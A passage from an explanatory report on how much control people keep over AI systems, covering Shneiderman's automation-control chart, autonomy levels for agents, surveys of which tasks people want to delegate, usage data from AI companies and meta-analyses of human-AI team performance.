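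Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a better design would have prevented. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, pilots can reverse a jet's thrust only when sensors in the landing gear show that the plane is on the ground. Interlocks are sensible, but they complicate his case, because each one takes a choice away from a person and gives it to a machine. Automation and control do trade off at this end of the chart, where he favours giving up some human control.

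The Utah pilot starts near the top right of his chart and moves downwards, since the software keeps doing the work while the doctors withdraw. He allowed for this shift in well-understood tasks, expecting designs to need less supervision once they had proved reliable, as lifts did after they replaced human operators. Choosing from a short list of acne creams may well become such a task. But the reason for reducing human control here is the cost of a doctor's time, rather than the need for speed that applies to airbags. Acne treatment is not urgent, so a doctor has time to look at every case.

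### Supertools, tele-bots and other metaphors

Shneiderman thinks that designers build the wrong systems partly because they have the wrong picture in mind. In another article from 2020, Shneiderman asked them to stop portraying AI systems as autonomous teammates and to describe them as appliances and devices that people operate. His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, devotes a chapter to each of four pairs of metaphors. The examples here come mostly from slides for a talk by Shneiderman (2021):

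| Common metaphor | Shneiderman's alternative | Examples of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | Camera controls, spelling correction, Bloomberg's financial terminals |
| Teammate | Tele-bot, a machine that a person operates remotely | NASA's Mars rovers, the da Vinci surgical robot |
| Assured autonomy, meaning a system that acts alone with guarantees that it is safe | Control centre | The control centre at Johns Hopkins University Hospital |
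| Social robot | Active appliance | Dishwashers, rice cookers, implanted pacemakers |

The metaphors suggest different ways to build the Utah system. A company that pictures an AI doctor will build something that talks to patients and gives them a decision, while one that pictures a supertool for dermatologists might build the version in which the software prepares the case and the doctor prescribes. The control centre is the most useful idea for the pilot's last stage. A doctor who reads 20 sampled cases may find nothing odd in any of them, but a display of all the cases could show that the system had recommended one cream twice as often since a software update. The display could also include a button to stop new prescriptions while someone investigated.

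A better metaphor does not guarantee more control, however. Shneiderman's slides list the pacemaker as an active appliance, but his 2020 paper puts it among the devices that must act too fast for human control. He also recommends designs that combine the two kinds of metaphor, and the book's chapter titles join each pair with "and", as in "Intelligent agents and supertools". *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes these designs as AI algorithms joined to human-centred thinking.

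### Five roles for the user

The most recent framework was written for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user. In the last column, an invented dermatology service shows each role with the doctor as the user:

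| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The doctor examines the patient and asks the AI about side effects |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The doctor interviews the patient while the AI compares treatments |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over | The AI runs the case and asks which cream would suit a patient with eczema |
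| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck | The doctor approves a finished prescription |
| 5 | Observer | Reads a log and can shut the agent down | The doctor looks through prescriptions that patients already have |

The doctors in Utah begin as approvers and become something close to observers. But an observer in this scheme can only watch or switch everything off, while a doctor who finds a mistake in a weekly sample can presumably also contact the patient and change the treatment. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in Utah is the patient. Read strictly, their scheme has no role for a doctor who supervises a service that other people use.

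Approval before action is level 5 of 10 on the older scale but level 4 of 5 on the newer one. The older scale describes a single decision, and the person's approval is a substantial part of it. The newer scale covers the whole job, and by the time the person is asked to approve anything, the agent has already planned the work, gathered the information and made most of the choices. For an agent that works through dozens of steps, the newer ranking better reflects how little the person has done.

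Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job. How much an agent asks of its user is therefore a design decision, however advanced the technology. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then gradually add human help until it met a required standard. Utah instead started with a doctor checking everything, which makes more sense when testing involves patients.

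The certificate would cover only one agent with a given set of tools in a given setting, and a significant change would require a new one. The same applies to the pilot. If Nolla replaced its AI model after the 500th patient, or added a stronger drug to the list, the earlier reviews would be much weaker evidence about the next prescription.

### What counts as control?

Whether automation and control trade off depends on what the person has to do to be in control. A person can set a system's goals and limits, or can check each thing it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor needs three minutes to check a prescription properly and that her time costs $150 an hour. Checking the first 100 patients takes five hours. If the service grew to 500 new patients a day, checking would take 25 hours of doctors' time a day. Each check would cost $7.50, more than the $4.99 that Bruce gives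 as the starting price of a month's service.

Here automation and human control do trade off. The company can pay doctors to check each prescription carefully and lose much of what it gained by automating, or it can give them less time for each one. A doctor who spends ten seconds on each case still approves every prescription, but her approval means very little. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and leave open how to prevent it.

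Limits don't have this drawback. Choosing which creams the system may prescribe takes the same effort for 100 patients as for 100,000, and the limit applies to every one of them. Shneiderman's claim holds for this kind of control, which his preferred pain-relief device also uses. The patient decides when to ask for relief, the software calculates the dose, and the hospital watches for problems. Nobody approves each dose, but a maximum always applies, just as the list of permitted creams applies to every prescription.

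But limits only prevent problems that someone anticipated, so doctors also need to look at actual cases. How much they learn depends on how many they check. Suppose that each patient gets one prescription, 1 prescription in 100 is wrong and doctors recognise every error. The chance of finding no errors in the first 100 patients is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even if the error rate were 3%, the chance would be about 5%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, doctors could rule out error rates above about 0.6% with about 95% confidence.

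If the error rate were 1%, a weekly sample of 20 cases would have only an 18% chance of including an error. Over ten weeks, that chance would rise to 87%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn how the system performs, but it doesn't protect patients whose cases aren't sampled. Requiring approval beforehand protects every patient, but each additional case adds to the reviewers' work.

Researchers often use the term "meaningful human control", which became common in debates about autonomous weapons, to exclude cases where a person takes part in a decision without controlling it. An example is a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the light means. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible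 for it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

The first condition would require the Utah system to change its recommendation when a patient is pregnant or allergic to an ingredient, whether or not a doctor looks at the case. The second would require someone at the company or in the clinic to know what the software does badly and to accept responsibility for its prescriptions. Neither condition requires anyone to approve every prescription, and a doctor who approved each one in ten seconds might satisfy neither. Shneiderman asks for something similar in his Issues in Science and Technology essay, again tying responsibility to being able to predict what a system will do.

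*Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses his chart to explain what goes wrong without such control. When a system has a lot of autonomy and people have little control, nobody knows whom to blame for a mistake, and users tend to defer to the system. But the paper labels the horizontal axis "AI autonomy" and recommends high autonomy together with high human control. If autonomy means operating without the user's involvement, as it does for Feng and colleagues, that combination is nearly contradictory. It makes sense only if someone else exercises the control or the user sets limits in advance.

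Shneiderman invited confusion by writing "automation/autonomy" as though the two words meant the same thing. His argument is much stronger for automation than for autonomy. A camera automates a great deal of work but has almost no autonomy, since it takes no picture until somebody presses the button.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of less human control object that people make many mistakes and that few users will learn the controls or bother to use them, according to an article in The Next Web (2022) on Shneiderman's book. Shneiderman answers that better design can deal with both problems, and that controls to start, operate and override a system have made products more reliable in practice.

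Interlocks answer the first objection well when designers can foresee the mistake. They help less when a doctor wrongly overrules a good recommendation, because no sensor can detect whether the doctor or the recommendation is right. On the second objection, better design can help people who don't know a control exists, as with ChatGPT's styles, but not people who delegated the task to avoid thinking about it.

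Another weakness is that the axes have no units. Tong gives a word processor with a spelling checker as an example of low automation and low control, while Shneiderman lists spelling correction among his supertools, which are meant to leave people firmly in control. Both placements are defensible, because the checker examines every word but changes few, and the writer can reject each correction but may not know how the software chose it. If two informed people can put a product this familiar in different places, the chart cannot show whether one new design gives people more control than another. Shneiderman accepted much of this in 2020, when he called for objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks.

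Some later writers therefore use the chart more to prompt discussion than to measure. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, says the main point is context, such as whether a task needs fast automatic action or whether people need to learn from doing it. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that automation and human control are independent.

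According to ZDNET's *Human-Centered AI, book review*, Shneiderman has also somewhat modified his stance since he and the reviewer discussed software that guessed what its users wanted. The reviewer recalls that people then expected agents to negotiate cheaper airline tickets and dismisses the idea with "As if," but Meta's Muse was booking travel four years after the book came out.

Shneiderman also listed problems that his framework did not solve, including how people can stay vigilant when they have less and less to do. A Utah doctor will face this problem if she finds nothing wrong in thirty-nine weekly samples and then opens the fortieth.

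## Which tasks do people want to hand over?

A framework such as Shneiderman's can show how much control a design gives people, but nobody wants to control everything, as Pattie Maes argued in 1997 using the example of a car mechanic. Researchers have since surveyed people about which tasks they would leave to AI, and AI companies have begun to publish data on what their users delegate. The survey results only partly match the usage data.

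### Four factors and 100 tasks

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that might explain why people delegate some tasks and keep others:

- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it and thinks it worthwhile.
- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how confident people are that they can do it.
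- **Risk:** how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do and whether somebody would have to answer for it.
- **Trust:** whether the person believes that the AI can do the task and will protect their interests, and how much they need it to explain itself.

They expected people to hand over tasks they found difficult and keep those they cared about. To test this, they collected 100 tasks, ranging from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer, and recruited about 1,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated one task on these factors. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Participants then chose between no AI, a person leading with AI assisting, AI leading with a person assisting, and AI alone.

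People most often wanted a person to lead with AI assisting, and few chose full automation. The four options were numbered from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation). Lubars and Tan counted an average of 3.5 or more as an overall preference for full automation, and none of the 100 tasks reached that level. The threshold was hard to reach, because only five people rated each task in each half of the survey. A single vote for "no AI" kept the average below 3.5 even if the other four people wanted full automation.

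Trust predicted people's choices best. Among those who imagined doing the task themselves, willingness to delegate correlated with belief in the AI's ability (0.52) and belief that it would protect their interests (0.48). People were less willing to delegate tasks that called for social skills (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22), whereas Lubars and Tan had expected the opposite relationship for this kind of difficulty. Risk, motivation and the need for an explanation had no statistically significant correlation with delegation.

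Motivation still seems to matter for some tasks. Reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged 1.8 on the delegation scale, while scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0. Participants considered scheduling the meeting riskier and rated the AI's ability at the two tasks about equally. But they found reading the story far more rewarding, which is probably why they wanted to do it themselves.

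Each participant rated only one task, so the survey can't distinguish people who trust AI with that particular task from people who trust it with everything. Participants also disagreed widely. Agreement among those who imagined doing the tasks themselves was 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Cleaning the house was among the most disputed tasks. In 2019 hardly anyone had used an AI system that could attempt most of the tasks on the list, so participants had to imagine one.

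### What workers want to keep

Six years later, for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that a person can do on a computer. The survey ran from January to May 2025. Workers rated only tasks from their own jobs that they had done before. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job, then rated how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

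For 46.1% of the tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of 3, but in arts, design and media the share was only 17.1%. Tax preparers were keenest to have AI schedule appointments with clients (5.00), and payroll clerks wanted it to record corrections to people's pay (4.60). Ticket clerks wanted to keep tracing lost baggage themselves (1.50), and editors wanted to write their own articles (1.60). The averages for single tasks are less reliable than the broader pattern, since only ten tax preparers, for example, took part. Overall, workers who wanted a task automated mostly hoped to free up time for more valuable work, and they were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed or feared losing their jobs over.

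Shao and colleagues also wanted to know how much of a part people should keep in each task. For this they devised the Human Agency Scale:

- **H1:** The AI agent handles the task alone.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to succeed.
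- **H5:** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

H5 gives the AI the least autonomy, the reverse of the five levels of Feng and colleagues, where 5 is the most autonomous. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group that mostly chose H5.

Shao and colleagues then asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners to rate the same tasks. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary for 47.5%, and a lower one for the remaining quarter. The experts rated most of the work of travel agents and computer programmers as H1.

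Shao and colleagues take the gap to mean that workers want more say than the technology requires. But they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A programmer who answered "considerable" may have meant that AI would write bad code if left alone, and might have been delighted to be wrong. The gap therefore combines a difference in wishes with a disagreement about what AI can do. The survey in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), which compares workers with AI developers, uses almost the same wording and has the same problem. H3 also includes the factual claim that the partners do better together, which a survey of wishes cannot confirm.

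In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report that, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much people wanted automation. The rest came from differences between people who rated the same task and from noise in individual answers. Two accountants may disagree about automating the same spreadsheet task more than the average accountant disagrees with the average editor about automating their work. A designer who knows only what the task is can't tell how much of it a given user will want to hand over, which is a good reason to let users choose.

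### Nine areas of life

Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with work, so Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about everyday life as well as work. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine domains, and showed every participant one randomly chosen scenario from each domain, which produced 2,601 ratings. Because everyone rated all nine domains, differences between the domains can't come from different people rating them.

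For the main question, participants rated how much of the task they would want to hand over if AI could handle all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

| Domain | Average | Examples of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking a trip, tracking a lost bag |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, coding |
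| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Managing subscriptions, combining accounts |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Claiming expenses, assessing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, designing games |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, coping with stress |

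Most of the averages are close to 2, "a moderate amount", but answers on some tasks were sharply divided. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none". Answers on mental health were more one-sided, with 31.8% choosing "none" and 10.0% "the entire amount".

Booking was only one of the five travel scenarios, and others, such as choosing a restaurant or making a packing list, involve little money and no commitment. The high score for travel therefore doesn't show that people want an AI agent to buy their flights. Wheeler and colleagues don't compare individual scenarios, because they averaged fewer than 60 ratings each. Despite the high score, the median participant would pay only $5 once, or $3 a month, for an automated travel task, compared with $15 or $8.99 for a workplace one.

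Both surveys include the task of tracking a lost bag. The ticket clerks questioned by Shao and colleagues wanted to keep this task, perhaps because it involves helping a customer, but it is a chore for the bag's owner. Whether someone wants to delegate a task may therefore depend on whether it is their job or an obstacle to something else.

### What predicts the wish to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how each factor relates to the wish for automation with the others held constant. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the 0-to-4 automation score for a one-point rise in that factor or, for earlier use, a "yes" answer.

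| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 |
| Wanting AI to take the lead in a team | 0.200 |
| Having used AI for this task before | 0.164 |
| Expecting to save money | 0.074 |
| Worrying that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 |
| Thinking the task needs collaboration | 0.012 (not significant) |
| Concern about privacy | 0.003 (not significant) |

Suppose two similar people rate the same scenario, and one trusts the agent "a lot" (4 out of 5) while the other trusts it "a little" (2). The model predicts that the first will want about 0.95 points more automation (2 × 0.473), slightly more than the difference between travel and mental health. Someone extremely worried about losing fulfilment would want only about 0.3 points less automation than someone who isn't worried at all.

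Trust was also the strongest predictor in 2019, so the finding has held over seven years and a complete change in the technology. This doesn't prove that raising trust would make people delegate more, because someone eager to be rid of a task may persuade themselves that the software can handle it. Neither survey tested whether people's trust was justified, so those who most wanted to delegate were not necessarily right to do so.

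The result for fulfilment is small, but it fits the earlier evidence. Lubars and Tan found a weak correlation in the same direction for tasks people enjoy, although it was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Shao and colleagues found a clearer correlation. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that doing an activity can have value apart from its result. If so, a better agent won't persuade everyone to delegate, since a person who writes stories for pleasure has little reason to have software write them faster.

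Privacy may well influence what people delegate, even though it adds nothing to the prediction once trust and the other factors are known. Participants were quite concerned about privacy in mental health and personal finance, with an average of 3.32 out of 5 in both. But the model controls for trust, so if a man trusts an agent less because it would see his bank statements, his reluctance to delegate counts as an effect of trust. The model also controls for domain, so its estimate for privacy leaves out any effect privacy has on the difference between, say, finance and travel.

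The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it, 62% had a positive attitude towards it and 54% used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least daily. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so the general public would probably want to delegate less than the participants did.

### Four choices instead of one

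Participants who wanted AI to do at least some of a task also described, in their own words, how it should do so. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% included a request for support, such as suggestions or explanations, and 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Both requests appeared in 25.6% of answers, while 40.6% included only a request for support and 22.4% only a request for execution.

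Whether people wanted support or wanted the AI to act for them depended on the task. For emotional distress, 91.9% of answers described support, while for scheduling appointments, 76.8% asked the AI to do the job. Even when handing over a task, some people set conditions. One participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription.

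Wheeler and colleagues divide delegation into four choices because a single scale from "human" to "AI" poorly describes the person with the appointment, who wants to do almost none of the work but keep the final decision. Execution is how much of the work the AI does, and collaboration is how involved the person remains during that work. Leadership is how far the AI directs the activity. Authority is the power to approve, change or stop important actions.

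The traveller going to Lisbon could set each of these differently. She might let an agent do all the searching and form-filling (execution) while she answers its questions about luggage and hotel districts as they come up (collaboration). She might let it decide whether to look at flights through Madrid (leadership) but insist on approving the payment herself (authority). On another trip she might want the agent to do the same amount of work but ask her nothing until the payment.

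The ratings give this idea some support. People who thought a task needed a lot of collaboration did not want less automation (the coefficient was 0.012), which suggests that collaboration is not simply the opposite of automation. Leadership is less clearly separate from automation, because people who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more.

The evidence for authority is thinner. Wheeler and colleagues never asked participants to rate authority, so the evidence comes only from the written answers, and just 8.8% of those included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. This is a weak basis for the paper's claim that people often want AI to act within limits while they keep the final say. Perhaps many participants took their final say for granted, since nobody had suggested that they might lose it. Describing an agent about to spend $900 and asking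 participants who should confirm the purchase would settle the matter better than an open question.

### What people do with AI

People's behaviour is a useful check on these wishes. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes regular reports on how people use it, called the Economic Index. It sorts conversations into five types and groups them under two headings:

| Heading | Type | What happens |
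|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user gives Claude a task, and it completes the task with little discussion |
| Automation | Feedback loop | The user asks for a result and then for corrections, such as a more casual email |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude develop the work together |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks for an explanation |

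In Claude's chat product, augmentation and automation have stayed fairly close. In January 2025, augmentation led by 56% to 41%. Automation was slightly ahead by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52% to 45% (*Economic primitives*, Anthropic, 2026). The company suggests that new features, such as memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively with Claude. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026.

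This looks much like the survey results, in which people wanted AI to do a moderate amount. But Anthropic's "automation" describes only who does the work. A user who asks for a translation, reads it and chooses whether to send it has automated the translating but kept the decision. Many of these automated conversations would therefore count as augmentation, if that means AI supporting a person who still decides.

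*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in chat, people who had signed up at least six months earlier collaborated with Claude more often and gave it fewer one-off instructions than newer users did. Anthropic had previously suggested that experienced users might automate more. The comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up. Wheeler and colleagues, however, found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. The two results are compatible, because a person may learn to hand over familiar tasks while still collaborating on harder ones.

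### The same task in a different product

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work through a long task by itself, and people also use it for writing and other jobs. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared how much Claude decided for itself in Claude Code and in its other products for individual users, chat and Cowork (an agent for longer tasks). It rated this autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

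Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of this difference arose because people use Claude Code for different things, such as building apps, which leave more to Claude's judgement. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more of the same kind of task. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median conversation that produced one in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had a single instruction from the user.

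Claude Code more often runs on Anthropic's most capable models, which might explain the difference, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its mid-range Sonnet models. The company concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That is plausible, because a chat assistant stops after every answer so the user can reply, while a coding agent keeps working until it has something to deliver. But people chose which product to use, and those who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code, so it is unclear from the data how much of the difference comes from the product and how much from its users.

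If the product makes a large difference, the surveys leave out something important. Wheeler and colleagues described each task but no interface, so participants had to imagine one. Someone who pictured a chat window may have wanted less automation than someone who pictured an agent that returns with finished work.

Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also suggests that people delegate more over time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a growing share of Codex users hand over tasks that would take an experienced person more than a full day. Programmers can often test what an agent produces, which may make them more willing to delegate than someone who wants help with a medical decision.

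### What heavy delegators hope for

The June report also contains a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to a sample of each person's sessions. People who used Claude in more automated ways thought AI could do more of their work. They were also more optimistic about its effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning over the next year. They reported learning as much from AI as other users did, though people can lose skills without noticing.

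The survey can't show whether delegating makes people optimistic or optimists delegate more, but it does show that heavy use of AI hasn't led most people to want everything automated. When Anthropic asked what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like in ten years, over half described meaningful work done together with AI, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Shao and colleagues found a similar division among workers who were much less likely to be AI enthusiasts.

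All of these people used Claude, and they were unusual even among Claude users. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Within the same occupations, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, so a more balanced sample might have shown less delegation. Other companies' data have a similar bias towards technical work. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in which programming made up 58% of the text the models processed. It also notes that most usage studies cover American platforms.

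Usage data also leave out people who lack either the tool or a reason to try it. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of Claude use in the winter of 2024–25. They take this as a sign of unmet demand. It may be, but the figure isn't adjusted for how many people hold those jobs, and some may work for employers who don't allow chatbots.

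### When the agent is real

Hypothetical questions have the opposite weakness, since people can approve of an agent they have never had to deal with. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who tried real agents were often unsure what they could delegate, how to steer the agent while it worked and how to recover from its mistakes. Some were reluctant to let it plan a trip, although travel came top in the later survey by Wheeler and colleagues. One said, "I would plan manually first, then compare." Using the agent to check their own plan would save that person no effort, but it may be a sensible way to find out whether to trust it next time.

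Workers may not get to choose which tasks they hand over. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference surveys mostly cover what workers want AI to do, while workers whose employers have already installed a system must accept the authority and accountability that come with it. A payroll clerk may be glad to have software take over pay corrections, but a ticket clerk who likes tracing lost bags may lose that task anyway and still have to answer to the passenger when the software can't find a bag.

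## Do people and AI perform better together than apart?

The ticket clerk who wants to keep tracing lost bags may be better at it than software, or worse, or the two may do best together. To find out, researchers need experiments rather than surveys of people's wishes. They have to measure how well people do a task alone, how well the AI system does it alone, and how well people do it with the system. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

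### Two comparisons

In an invented example, an inspector working alone judges 70 of 100 machine parts correctly, an AI system alone judges 85 correctly, and the inspector judges 80 correctly with the system's advice. The inspector gets 10 more parts right with the advice than without it. Synergy would mean that the person and the AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. There is none here, because the system alone gets 5 more parts right than the two do together.

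The comparison that matters depends on the options open to the designer. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the AI system can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is between the doctor with the system and the doctor without it. A factory owner who could use either an inspector or the system alone can justify paying for both only if there is synergy, meaning that the two together outperform the better of them alone. Some papers call the gain over the person alone "human augmentation", but a design that augments people in the sense of leaving the decision to them may produce no gain.

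Experiments measure performance in different units, such as correct answers, minutes or essay marks. To combine the results, statisticians use Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it.

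### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large synthesis. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Results varied widely around the average. Combinations beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better at the task (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). They also did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (0.19). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks are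 easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to software.

Most of those experiments used simple classifiers rather than today's AI models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Generative AI can discuss a problem, not only label it, so the hope was that it would make a better partner. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), tested this in *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents carry out and update a meta-analysis of generative AI experiments. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

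| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The figures show that the earlier pattern continued after the technology changed, but the intervals for the two years overlap, so they don't show that combinations have become worse.

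The figure for synergy is based on much less evidence than the figure for the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI working alone. Researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to manage the whole task, which is when synergy is hardest to achieve.

The method of comparison also tends to make g slightly negative. Each experiment compares the pair with the person or the AI, whichever scored higher, and that depends partly on luck. Even if the person, the AI and the pair were equally good, the higher of the two separate scores would tend to overstate ability. With 50 independent measurements of each, this would lower g by about 0.08, which is too little to explain the shortfall.

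### How far to trust an automated review

AutoAnalysis began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. An agent follows citations to and from every accepted paper, which had produced 15,495 records by October. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the scores, sample sizes and details of each experiment. The cycle repeats on a schedule, so new studies can change the result.

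The agents run on OpenAI models, and an auditing agent built on Anthropic's Claude rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the extracted averages, spreads or sample sizes. However, models from different companies can make the same mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. That description seems right, because if 5% of papers contained an extraction error, a sample of 30 would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

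Errors of this kind probably wouldn't reverse the main findings. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results lowered the gain over people alone only to 0.45 and shrank the shortfall to −0.20. The selection of papers is a bigger concern. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed work in English, and since peer review is slow, many of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard check for missing studies found none, though it can't rule them out.

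The experiments also differed greatly. More than 90% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular product. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that went with better results:

- **Relative ability:** people gained much more from AI when it was better at the task than they were (p = 0.007).
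- **Division of labour:** when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, both the gain over the person (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were greater.
- **Explanations:** people gained more when the AI explained its output (p = 0.002).

The result for division of labour is more useful to a designer than the unsurprising finding that a stronger helper helps more, and it fits the 2024 explanation of why creative tasks went better. But it still needs a proper experiment. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not adjust for the number of tests, and ten such tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways. In the earlier meta-analysis, only 3 of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support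 a conclusion.

Explanations had made no detectable difference in 2024. The new association may reflect better explanations from generative AI, or the kinds of task where researchers provide them. The next section covers better evidence, from experiments that vary the explanation but keep the task the same.

### Why a stronger AI can make a worse pair

In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 data, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The pair could therefore beat the AI only if the person overruled it at the right moments. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks, including these two:

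| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying bird pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment did not measure what participants knew about their own ability. If the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the two would disagree on about 48 of 100 hotel reviews. The AI would be right in 33 of those cases, and the person would have to work out which ones. Someone who always followed the AI would get 73 reviews right, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 88. The participants got 69, which is 4 fewer than if they had always followed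 the AI.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for synergy by recording whether the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were each right or wrong. For a yes-or-no question, and assuming that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, their definitions lead to two equations:

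- Accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = share of cases where the person corrects the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it
- Accuracy together − accuracy of the person = share of cases where the AI corrects the person − share where it misleads them

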